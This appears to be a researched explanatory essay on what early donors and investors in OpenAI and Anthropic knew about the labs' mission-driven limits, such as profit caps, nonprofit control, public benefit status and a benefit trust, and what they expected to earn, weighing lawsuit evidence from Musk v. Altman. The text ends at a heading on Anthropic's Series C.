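# What early investors in mission-driven AI labs knew and expected

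## What does an investor in a mission-driven AI lab agree to?

A mission-driven AI lab develops artificial intelligence and has founding documents that put a public purpose above or alongside profit. The two best known are OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Both went on to raise billions of dollars under terms that limit investors' control and, in OpenAI's case, once limited their earnings. According to a Fortune (2026) article on a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, only three for-profit companies have ever had guardians of a mission with the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

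The early backers of these labs are the donors and investors who committed money before the labs had a large business. At OpenAI that means everyone up to Microsoft's 2019 investment, and at Anthropic everyone up to the 2023 Series C round. Judging whether they knew about the limits, and whether they expected to make money anyway, requires knowing what an investor normally gets.

### The ordinary venture deal

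A venture capital fund pools money from outside institutions and buys stakes in young companies. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, describes the usual terms. Founders and employees hold common stock. Investors hold convertible preferred stock, which carries a liquidation preference: if someone buys the company, the preferred holders receive a fixed sum, typically the amount they put in, before the common holders receive anything. "Convertible" means that they may give up the fixed sum and take a proportional share of the price instead. With a single investor who pays *I* for a fraction *s* of the company, a sale at price *V* yields

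max( min(*I*, *V*), *s* × *V* ).

Suppose the investor pays $10 million for 20 per cent of the company. If the company sells for $30 million, the investor takes the $10 million preference, since 20 per cent would be only $6 million. If it sells for $500 million, the investor converts and takes $100 million. The preference protects the investor when the sale price is low, but the investor hopes to convert, and the return from converting has no upper limit.

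The lack of a ceiling on returns matters because most of these investments lose money. Levine (2020), in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*, reports data from the venture firm Correlation Ventures in which 65 per cent of investment rounds returned less than was invested, and only 4 per cent returned more than ten times the investment. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, compared the same firm's figures with investors' more optimistic long-standing rule of thumb that a third of companies fail, a third return the money invested and a third do well. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, found the same kind of skew among early-stage investments on AngelList, with a few enormous winners dominating the results. A fund's returns therefore depend on one or two companies, which it cannot identify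 in advance.

A fund that leads a major round also usually takes a board seat, so founders come to share control with investors over time, and investors sometimes gain a majority. Investors commonly hold vetoes over strategic decisions too. Weiss explains that these rights compensate for founders knowing much more than investors about their technology and their own abilities. For instance, an investor might veto a financing round because they suspect the founders are favouring the fund that backed their previous startup.

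Investors have formal control through votes, board seats and vetoes. They have informal control through leverage from supplying something the company cannot do without, such as money, computing power or key people. The classic form is staged financing, in which investors pay in successive rounds instead of all at once. As the cash runs down, the company has to satisfy whoever will fund the next round. It can look for money elsewhere, but new investors take existing investors' reluctance as a warning. Weiss quotes the finance scholar William Sahlman, who called staging "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist".

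### How a mission changes the deal

Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have used five arrangements that depart from this pattern. Some require investors to give up much more than others.

A nonprofit parent takes the most control from investors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its donors get no stake. When a nonprofit sets up and controls a company, investors can buy a share of the company's proceeds, but the nonprofit's board, which they do not elect, makes the final decisions. OpenAI (2019) announced a structure based on this arrangement when it first sought investors.

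The owners of a limited liability company, or LLC, largely write its rules themselves, in an operating agreement. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe duties to its shareholders, but an LLC's agreement can reduce those duties, remove them, or replace them with a duty to something else. OpenAI started with a limited partnership and later moved to an LLC. Not For Private Gain, a series of open letters about OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the LLC had a duty to put the mission first because OpenAI had written that duty into the operating agreement. Venture funds tend to avoid LLCs, mainly for tax reasons, and Weiss cites an estimate that under 6 per cent of American startups use the form.

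A public benefit corporation (PBC) departs much less from an ordinary company. It is a for-profit corporation whose investors can keep their preferred stock, board seats and vetoes, but its directors have a different duty. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, tells PBC directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this gives the board "legal latitude". Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgment could approve it. This protects a board that puts revenue first about as well as one that puts safety first. Weiss doubts that the form adds much, because courts already give directors of ordinary corporations wide discretion, and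 notes that no shareholder is known to have sued in Delaware to enforce a PBC's mission.

A profit cap limits an investor's return to a fixed multiple of the investment, and anything above it goes elsewhere, in OpenAI's case to the nonprofit. This matters to a venture fund because it relies on a few very large returns to make up for the rest of its investments. Take a fund with 25 equal stakes, one of which returns fifty times its cost. That single company pays back the whole fund twice. Under a cap of ten times, it pays back only 40 per cent of the fund. A cap of a hundred times, the figure for OpenAI's first round, makes no difference in this example, and some critics said at the time that it was too high to matter.

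A cap can also change which risks an investor will support, sometimes in ways its designers don't want. Weiss imagines a company worth $100 million, half of it owned by one investor, and a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An uncapped investor would gain $2.5 million on average and favour the feature. An investor whose payout is capped at $50 million would get none of the increase but share in any fall, losing $2.5 million on average, and so would have a financial reason to object.

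With an independent trust, investors keep their whole economic claim but give up the right to elect part of the board. Trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of shares, used mainly to elect directors. The leading example is Anthropic's trust, which can elect more directors in steps until it chooses a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

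All five devices rearrange formal rights, but none of them removes informal control. In an example from Weiss, a startup's controllers care only about the good of society. Their product would be worth 5 units to society if released now and 15 if released later with an extra safety feature. The startup's only investor has no vote, but threatens to cut off funding unless the product is released at once. Without funding the startup would close, which would be worth 0, so the controllers release the product without the feature. That is the best option they have left, but society ends up 10 units worse off than it would have been without the threat. Anyone who wants to know whether a limit will hold therefore has to ask whose support the company most needs.

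A cap on financial returns also fails to limit the other benefits that strategic investors seek. These are companies that invest partly for commercial reasons, such as cloud sales or early access to technology. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture units in which only 11 per cent ranked financial goals above strategic ones.

### What "knew" and "expected" can mean

Saying that a backer knew about a limit may mean only that the lab disclosed it in papers the backer signed. OpenAI gave a clear example in 2019, when it announced that all investors had signed agreements placing its charter ahead of their financial stake.

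An investor can read the terms without understanding them. Someone might read that trustees will elect some directors and not realize that the investors' own directors may end up in a minority, or read that a board must "balance" several interests and assume that somebody has a right to enforce the balance. Investors also need to understand how the limits can be overridden. An investor who understood a supermajority clause would know that a large enough vote could set the limit aside, which makes it weaker than it first appears.

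An investor may also understand a limit without expecting it to hold. A fund might accept a cap while expecting the company to renegotiate it the next time it needs a lot of money. OpenAI's announcement left some room for that expectation. In it, OpenAI promised a lasting commitment to the mission but said only this about the structure: "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

The idea that early backers "assumed commercial success would follow" also needs to be broken down, because it combines three largely unrelated claims.

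On the long-shot view, success was possible but unlikely, which is how venture investors normally see nearly everything in their portfolios. On the mission-pays view, the mission would itself produce success, because customers prefer a product they can trust and talented staff prefer to work for a lab that takes safety seriously. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's founders hold something close to this view, that safety and social benefit "go hand in hand with profits and commercial success". This is the company's own counsel describing the founders, so it is not evidence of what any investor thought. On the give-way view, the lab would succeed and the limits would then yield to that success.

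A backer could hold the long-shot view and neither of the others. Suppose an investor gives a lab a 2 per cent chance of returning a hundred times the investment and a 98 per cent chance of returning nothing. The expected return is twice the investment, which makes the bet attractive. The investor needs no opinion on whether customers value safety, and need not expect anyone to break a promise, since capping returns at a hundred times the investment would not change the calculation. Showing that a backer hoped for an enormous return therefore does not prove that the backer assumed success, let alone that the backer thought the mission was just for show.

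An investor who holds the mission-pays view can sincerely believe that the limits will bind, because if safety and revenue go together, the limits will seldom cost anything. Only the give-way view conflicts with that belief. Saying that an investor who publicly praised the mission held the give-way view is the most serious of these claims, so it needs better evidence than the others.

### What could count as evidence

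Contracts can establish whether a lab disclosed a limit and on what terms, but they are weak evidence that an investor understood it and almost no evidence of what the investor privately expected. The best sources for private expectations are emails and investment memos from the time, though an email to a founder from someone who wants a place in the round is partly a sales pitch. Testimony is subject to cross-examination but comes years later. Interviews usually come years later too, without cross-examination. Conduct under pressure, such as demanding that a cap be lifted or refusing to fund the next round, is good evidence of what an investor wants once the limit costs them money. It is weaker evidence of what the investor believed at the start, since people who meant to keep a bargain sometimes change their minds when it becomes expensive.

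Courts often face this problem. *Evidence based on recollection* (Leggatt, 2013) is a passage from an English judge's judgment in *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another*, a dispute over advice on an investment in a public share offering. Leggatt held that memory is especially unreliable about past beliefs, because people revise them to fit what they believe now, and that a judge in a commercial case should place little if any weight on recollections of what people said in meetings. In *Judging Truth from Memory*, Popplewell, another senior English judge, agrees about past beliefs but thinks Leggatt goes too far. He argues that pride, loyalty and wishful thinking can distort a memory as it forms, so a note written the same afternoon may already contain the error.

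The experiments mostly support the judges' view. *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* (Cassar and Craig, 2009) studied 198 people who had tried to start a business and given up. While still trying, each had estimated the chance of success. Afterwards, they remembered their estimates as 18.5 percentage points lower, on average, than they had been. All of these people had failed, so the study does not directly cover backers whose investments succeeded. But *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that recalled expectations shifted towards the outcome whether it was good or bad, although participants did not come to see that outcome as more foreseeable. If the same pattern applies to investors, the backers of a lab that became very valuable will tend to remember being more confident than they were, and to recall a long-shot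 bet as one they assumed would succeed.

Vanity biases investors' memories in the same direction. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, Walters and Fernbach (2021) asked 411 American investors to recall the returns on their two most consequential stocks and then look them up. For the most consequential stock, they remembered an average gain of 44.1 per cent, but the actual figure was 39.8 per cent. These were private individuals with modest portfolios. Professional funds keep better records of their returns, but not necessarily of what they expected from a trust or a profit cap.

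Self-interest can also shape what backers remember. A donor suing a lab gains by remembering a firm promise. An investor who made a large profit may prefer to remember caring about the mission, or having expected the profit, depending on the audience. Recollections that go against a backer's own interests deserve more trust.

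## What were OpenAI's first donors and investors told?

Donors funded the OpenAI nonprofit from late 2015. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, whose first investors included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP that July. Much of the evidence about these dealings comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves.

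### Donors to the nonprofit

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, proposed the lab to Musk in May 2015. In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world". In June he added that a foundation would own the technology. Musk answered "Agree on all", according to Field's list of trial exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI told the public much the same that December, writing in its first blog post that "our aim is to build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (quoted in Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

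The founders were more guarded in the certificate of incorporation, which carries more legal weight than a blog post. They declared that the corporation did not exist for anyone's private gain, and that it would seek to release its technology as open source. But *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes a qualifier at the end of the open-source promise, "when applicable", and explains that American law lets a charity create a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. A donor who read the certificate closely would have found nothing in either promise that ruled out outside investors in a subsidiary.

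OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges, a figure Musk had pushed for. He told Altman in an email, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide" (Fortune, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024). He gave about $38 million. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's pretrial ruling lists payments of $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020 (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw, 2026). At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed Musk about the gap between his pledge and his payments (The Next Web, *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*).

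Much of the money went through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction. In return, the sponsor, here Vanguard or Fidelity, owns the money, and the donor may only advise on where it goes. Musk acknowledged on the stand that no contract with OpenAI set terms for the gifts. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he told the court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), he said he had relied on his understanding of the founding mission and on the corporate charter.

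The evidence on what Musk wanted is mixed. In an email of November 2015, which Field lists among the exhibits, he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. In December 2016 he told colleagues at another of his companies that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake. By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not cover their costs, and they negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company. One draft gave him 51.2 per cent of the shares. OpenAI says that he also created a public benefit corporation for the purpose, and that the talks failed because he demanded absolute control. Yet Gonzalez Rogers's order records that he insisted throughout on OpenAI remaining a "philanthropic endeavor". Years later he turned down equity in OpenAI because, he testified, the offer "felt like a bribe" (Michigan Public 2026). He gave up a great deal by refusing the shares, so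 the refusal is better evidence of his attitude than his testimony.

On 20 September 2017 Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying a nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, gave similar assurances. In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a social purpose.

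These notes are the strongest evidence that OpenAI's leaders told a donor something they did not believe, but they are relevant to only part of Musk's contributions. He had already stopped his quarterly payments, and the rent he paid after leaving the board in February 2018 came to just under $10 million, about a quarter of his total contributions.

Less is known about the other donors. Hoffman covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld his money, according to OpenAI. In an email in Field's list, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, passed on a remark by Altman that Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in the effective altruism movement, was "irked" by the for-profit plans and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. If this third-hand account is accurate, the nonprofit form mattered to at least one potential funder. Karnofsky was still on the nonprofit's board when OpenAI announced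 the for-profit arm in March 2019.

Musk received advance notice of that arm. On 31 August 2018 Altman sent him a draft of its terms, and Musk did not reply. He testified that he read "just the headline", according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026). On 6 March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement. Musk's only recorded response came five days later, when he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the venture.

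What Altman left out may matter more. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that he told Musk how high the profit caps were, or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. At trial, Savitt asked Musk about his earlier testimony that a for-profit arm was acceptable if it capped investors' profits. Musk answered, "It depends on how high the cap is," and said that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was really a for-profit (Fortune, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026). OpenAI published the cap for its first round, a hundred times the investment, but not the total that investors could take before the nonprofit received anything. Gonzalez Rogers, citing testimony on OpenAI's behalf, put that total "north of $250 billion".

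### What the verdict left open

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had misled Musk or broken a charitable trust, or whether he had attached conditions to his gifts. In January, she had ruled that the evidence about the conditions conflicted enough to need a trial.

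The verdict bears on what Musk knew. He argued that the time limit for suing should start only when he discovered, years later, how far OpenAI had moved from its mission. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that no juror agreed. The jurors evidently thought that he knew enough much earlier, or should have. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, went further in Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). She said that the timing defence largely overlapped with the defence on the merits, since both relied on evidence that Musk had long known the mission would take billions of dollars. Eddy was on the winning side, and her claim is too strong, because someone can learn of a broken promise in time to sue and still have been deceived when it was made. Musk was seeking permission to appeal in late May.

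### The first equity investors

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners supply money without managing it. The nonprofit owned the general partner, so the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. OpenAI said in its March 2019 announcement that only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about paying investors. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors then received nothing.

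The investors' paperwork began with a notice in a purple box, which Aprill and colleagues reproduce. In it OpenAI warned that the partnership "may never make a profit" and that the general partner could reinvest any or all of the cash flow in research without any obligation to the limited partners. The reinvestment clause was arguably harsher than the hundredfold cap, which drew more attention but would cost investors nothing until they had made a hundred times their money. Under the clause, OpenAI could earn billions and lawfully pay investors nothing for as long as the nonprofit's board preferred to spend the money on research.

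Aprill and colleagues found OpenAI's best-known warning, that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", in the operating agreement of a later company, the LLC in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The 2019 notice does not include that line. Neither does the opening notice of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a vehicle holding investments in OpenAI, though it repeats the warning about the mission.

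But the wording is older than the 2019 round. Courthouse News reported from the trial that the draft terms Altman sent to Musk on 31 August 2018 had a bold heading with an instruction to see any contribution "in the spirit of a donation". This is the earliest known use, more than six months before the announcement. It does not prove that Khosla Ventures or Hoffman's foundation signed a document containing the phrase, but they very probably heard the message in some form, because Altman told Musk in March 2019 that OpenAI had raised the round so that all investors "are clear that they should never expect a profit".

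In the later agreement, the sentence about donations continues with a warning that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the broad range of tasks people can. An investor could lose out if OpenAI failed, as most startups do, if it succeeded but its board kept the money for research, or if it succeeded so completely that money no longer mattered much. Only the board's power over the money is a governance limit, and an investor who read the whole warning as a colourful description of startup risk would have missed it.

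OpenAI did not promise a profit, and it had no business plan. It wrote in the announcement that it was working on technology, not products, and that it hoped to figure out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". In a 2019 interview with StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, Altman said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no current plans to make any. NDTV's *Old Video* quotes him as saying, "We have no idea how we may one day generate revenue."

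Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, told Fortune in 2026 that his $50 million investment in OpenAI, at a valuation of $1 billion, was twice the size of any first cheque he had written in 40 years (Lazarus 2026, *OpenAI's original VC bet*). He said he also sent the firm's own investors a letter of apology, the only one in its history, explaining that he knew how "foolhardy" the deal looked and was doing it anyway. As he remembers it, he invested because Google and the Chinese company Baidu were racing ahead in AI and he did not want Chinese efforts to dominate the West.

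Khosla was recalling this seven years later, after his bet had paid off enormously, so hindsight may have inflated the confidence he remembers. He also remembers how reckless the deal looked, which makes his account more credible, although it flatters an investor to have backed a company when it looked foolish. The letter would be much better evidence than the interview. If he describes it correctly, it fits the long-shot view, since an investor who took commercial success for granted would have had little to apologise for. He does not make clear what he thought of the cap or of the nonprofit's control. "Foolhardy" could refer to either of them, or to paying a billion-dollar valuation for a lab with no revenue.

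Hoffman was much closer to OpenAI. He had been a donor, sat on the nonprofit's board when OpenAI announced the new structure, and was also a director of Microsoft. He invested through a charitable foundation, so the gains would go to charity. In a private 2022 message quoted in Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, Altman recalled that Hoffman "supported us in a moment where no one else would" and credited him with an important part in the first Microsoft deal. As a director of the nonprofit, Hoffman helped exercise the control that limited investors, so he was better placed than any other early backer to understand it.

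### When the hundredfold cap would bind

A cap has no effect until the investor's share of the company is worth more than the maximum payout. Khosla's maximum was $5 billion, 100 times his $50 million investment. He had bought 5 per cent of OpenAI, so the cap would have affected him only if the company was worth more than $100 billion. Any value of his share above $5 billion would then have gone to the nonprofit.

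This assumes that he still owned 5 per cent. In practice a growing company keeps issuing new shares to investors and staff, which dilutes everyone else. If it sells a fifth of itself in a new round, a holder of 5 per cent is left with 4 per cent. In general, if an investor pays *I* for a fraction *s* of the company, keeps a proportion *r* of that stake after dilution, and has a cap of *m* times the investment, the cap starts to bind at a company value of

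*V* = (*m* × *I*) / (*r* × *s*).

More dilution makes *r* smaller and raises the threshold. The table shows the effect on Khosla's investment if OpenAI had sold a fifth of the company in each later round.

| Later rounds | Stake remaining | Company value at which the cap binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $100 billion |
| 3 | 2.56% | $195 billion |
| 5 | 1.64% | $305 billion |
| 9 | 0.67% | $745 billion |
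| 10 | 0.54% | $931 billion |

In May 2026 AP gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. An undiluted 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, more than eight times Khosla's maximum. At that valuation, the cap would limit his return unless his stake had shrunk below 0.59 per cent, a loss of 88 per cent of his original share. That would take ten funding rounds of the size in the table.

The comparison is hypothetical, because OpenAI has since removed the caps. It also treats the valuation as cash, whereas the cap applied to money that OpenAI paid out. Still, it shows how the same term could look trivial in 2019 and expensive in 2026. When Khosla invested, OpenAI had no product and the cap was a hundred times the price he had just paid, so he could accept it without much thought.

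### Microsoft

Microsoft knew about OpenAI's charitable purpose almost from the start. In a slide deck from August 2016, when Microsoft was trying to win OpenAI as a cloud customer, its staff described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, including that deck, cautions that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's case. Microsoft executives might also have written emails discussing OpenAI's mission approvingly, or carefully checking their legal position, that were not among the exhibits. The emails that Musk's side filed are genuine and were written at the time.

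Microsoft emails described by GeekWire show little early faith in OpenAI. In August 2017 the executive Jason Zander rejected a request for a huge amount of computing power, saying that he would not "take a complete bath" on the deal, and OpenAI went to Google for that project. By January 2018 an expanded partnership had few supporters inside Microsoft. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, said he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI. But he also worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, on the way out. At this stage the executives were weighing publicity and cloud sales. In the emails GeekWire describes from these months, no one at Microsoft predicts a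 large return on an investment in OpenAI.

Altman then told Microsoft about plans for a new commercial venture. On 7 March 2018 Scott wrote to colleagues: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine, "ideologically", that they had paid for an open research effort so that OpenAI "could then go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers used this email to argue that Microsoft knew OpenAI was betraying its donors. But according to Gonzalez Rogers's order, the plan Altman had shared was for a business selling AI training hardware and related services. Scott was not reacting to the capped-profit partnership, which OpenAI announced a year later, and this slightly weakens the lawyers' argument.

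Scott testified in May 2026 that in the email he had been asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue its commercial plans, and had not meant to raise a larger question about its mission, GeekWire reported. The donor he had in mind was his friend Hoffman, not Musk. Over dinner with Altman later in 2018, Scott learned that Hoffman was himself investing in the for-profit arm and joining the nonprofit's board. He also heard about the capped-profit structure, which he called "surprising and interesting".

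The part about Hoffman is plausible, and his investment would have answered Scott's question about that one donor. The rest fits less well with what Scott wrote. He contrasted open with closed and used the word "ideologically", which suggests that he was thinking about what the donors believed they were paying for. His memory also failed on a related point. He testified that when he wrote the email he did not know whether OpenAI released its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer then produced an earlier message, which Scott confirmed receiving, in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, told him that OpenAI had been sharing its work openly "per their basic tenet". Scott's 2018 email is a better guide than his testimony to what he thought in 2018.

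By the summer of 2019 Scott had changed his mind about OpenAI, mainly because of Google. On 12 June he emailed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had once been dismissive of labs like OpenAI and DeepMind. He "got very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training AI models (*Thoughts on OpenAI*, Internal Tech Emails, 2024). Gates still wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, according to Nadella's deposition. In a memo to the board, Scott and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked for $1 billion, arguing partly that Azure needed a customer demanding enough to show what infrastructure Microsoft should build.

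The agreement limited Microsoft's profits from this investment to $20 billion, twenty times what it put in. OpenAI declined to tell Kahn the figure at the time. In a filing that Heath quotes, Musk's lawyers say that OpenAI kept it out of the public announcement at Microsoft's request. On 14 July 2019, Hood wrote to Nadella and others that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure, where no cap applied.

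Later figures partly support her claim. GeekWire cites a report by The Information that Microsoft's total revenue related to OpenAI exceeded $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, more than the cap on its first investment. But that figure doesn't subtract costs, and a Microsoft executive testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI had passed $100 billion.

Microsoft also obtained powers that the first investors lacked. GeekWire found from an OpenAI memo of June 2019 that the partnership agreement required limited partners to approve "Major Decisions" by a majority of the money contributed, and that Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. Microsoft could therefore block changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. If its share reflects its $1 billion, all the other limited partners together had put in less than $180 million. Khosla's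 $50 million would be over a quarter of that, yet he could not block anything. Three months before the memo, OpenAI had said it would merge with a like-minded organisation even if investors got nothing, but under these terms such a merger would have needed Microsoft's consent.

In the same deal, Microsoft received an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. Brockman told Kahn that this did not conflict with the mission, because OpenAI could choose which technologies to license and would refuse any licence contrary to its purpose. Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion but put in only half at first, hoping that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". If so, this was ordinary staged financing. But the lawyers are suing Microsoft, and their account quotes only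 a few words from a document.

Microsoft argued that nobody had told it of any conditions on Musk's gifts and that its own checks had found none. Those checks may not have covered everything. When Musk's lawyer asked whether Microsoft had reviewed the deal for compliance with nonprofit law, Scott said that he did not know and that others had handled the legal work. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January that a jury could reasonably conclude Microsoft knew of a breach, but the verdict on timing ended the claim without settling whether it did.

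### How far their knowledge went

Everyone who invested in OpenAI in 2019 signed papers setting out the limits. The donors had only a certificate of incorporation, some emails and a public mission. Musk understood the nonprofit form well enough to propose alternatives to it in 2015, and by September 2017 he doubted it would last. He kept paying OpenAI's rent after his co-founders reassured him, which suggests he was at least partly convinced. No comparable evidence exists for most of the other donors.

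Hoffman must have understood how the nonprofit's control worked, because he helped exercise it. Khosla clearly understood that he might lose his money, but it is not known whether he considered the board's power to withhold profits if OpenAI succeeded. No public document from 2019 shows whether either man expected the limits to last if OpenAI became a great commercial success.

Microsoft's understanding is the best documented. Its executives knew about the mission, worked out roughly what the cap would cost them, and negotiated a veto over changes to the structure. Hood's email is the only record from the time of how a 2019 investor judged one of the limits. She thought the cap would barely matter because she expected Microsoft to earn most of its money from a part of the deal that the cap did not cover, not because she predicted that OpenAI would abandon it.

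## What were Anthropic's early investors told?

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and nine colleagues, and they started Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. According to VentureBeat, they left because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction after it took $1 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic had raised more than $1.1 billion in three rounds by May 2023. Far less of its founders' private correspondence with investors is public than in OpenAI's case, so the evidence is mainly the company's announcements, its charter, and people's accounts of conversations.

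### Series A: research first

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million Series A that Anthropic (2021) announced in May 2021. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; James McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder concerned with the dangers of new technologies. Tallinn and Moskovitz were already major funders of work on the risks of advanced AI, and Tallinn has since argued that his money displaced money from investors who cared less about safety.

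Anthropic said it would spend the money on computationally intensive research to make AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret. Amodei expected the company "to concentrate on research in the immediate term" and to deploy its systems later. The announcement contains no product, customer or revenue forecast. But according to VentureBeat, Amodei already saw many opportunities to create commercial value from the work. Daniela Amodei said in an early interview that a public benefit corporation could choose to focus on research, as Anthropic was then doing, or on products, "including down the road for revenue".

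The Series A investors accepted at least two limits, one of which was Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. The company's purpose in its earliest charter, from 2021, was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Later versions replaced those words with "the long term benefit of humanity".

The other was the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", a forerunner of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says in a footnote to its 2023 description of the trust that it wrote the committee into the Series A investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023. Anthropic does not say how many directors the committee could eventually have elected, or whether stockholders could have overruled it.

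The footnote is the company's own account, written two years after the event, but its claim is specific, and the investors who signed the documents are best placed to contradict it. If it is right, Tallinn and the other investors knew from the start that somebody other than stockholders would choose part of the board. The public did not know this because Anthropic left the committee out of its 2021 announcement.

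### Series B: $500 million without a vote

Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million Series B in 2022. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda, supplied $500 million (86 per cent) of the round, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*.

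Anthropic again described a research programme. It had about 40 employees and planned to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of models that take a lot of computing power to train. It was vague about limits. Daniela Amodei said the company was making sure it had "the culture and governance" to keep developing safe systems as it grew, but Anthropic did not mention the committee. It is not known what the FTX investors learned about the committee privately.

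Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had adopted AI risk as a cause. The announcement includes no statement from him, so it does not show how much of his interest was in safety and how much in profit.

His shares carried no voting rights, according to Cryptonewz (2024). This is consistent with Anthropic's charter, which provides for a class of non-voting preferred stock. Whichever side asked for the term, the investor who supplied most of the round could not vote on directors or company governance.

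FTX's lack of voting rights soon became important. The company collapsed in November 2022, and its stake passed to a bankruptcy estate whose job was to recover money for creditors. In February 2024 a court allowed the estate to sell the stake, which was by then around 8 per cent of Anthropic. Blockworks valued it at about $1.4 billion, nearly three times what FTX had paid. A lab can choose investors who share its mission, but those investors may not keep their shares. If FTX's shares had carried votes, Anthropic's governance would have depended partly on whoever bought them from the estate.

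### Series C: products and a board seat

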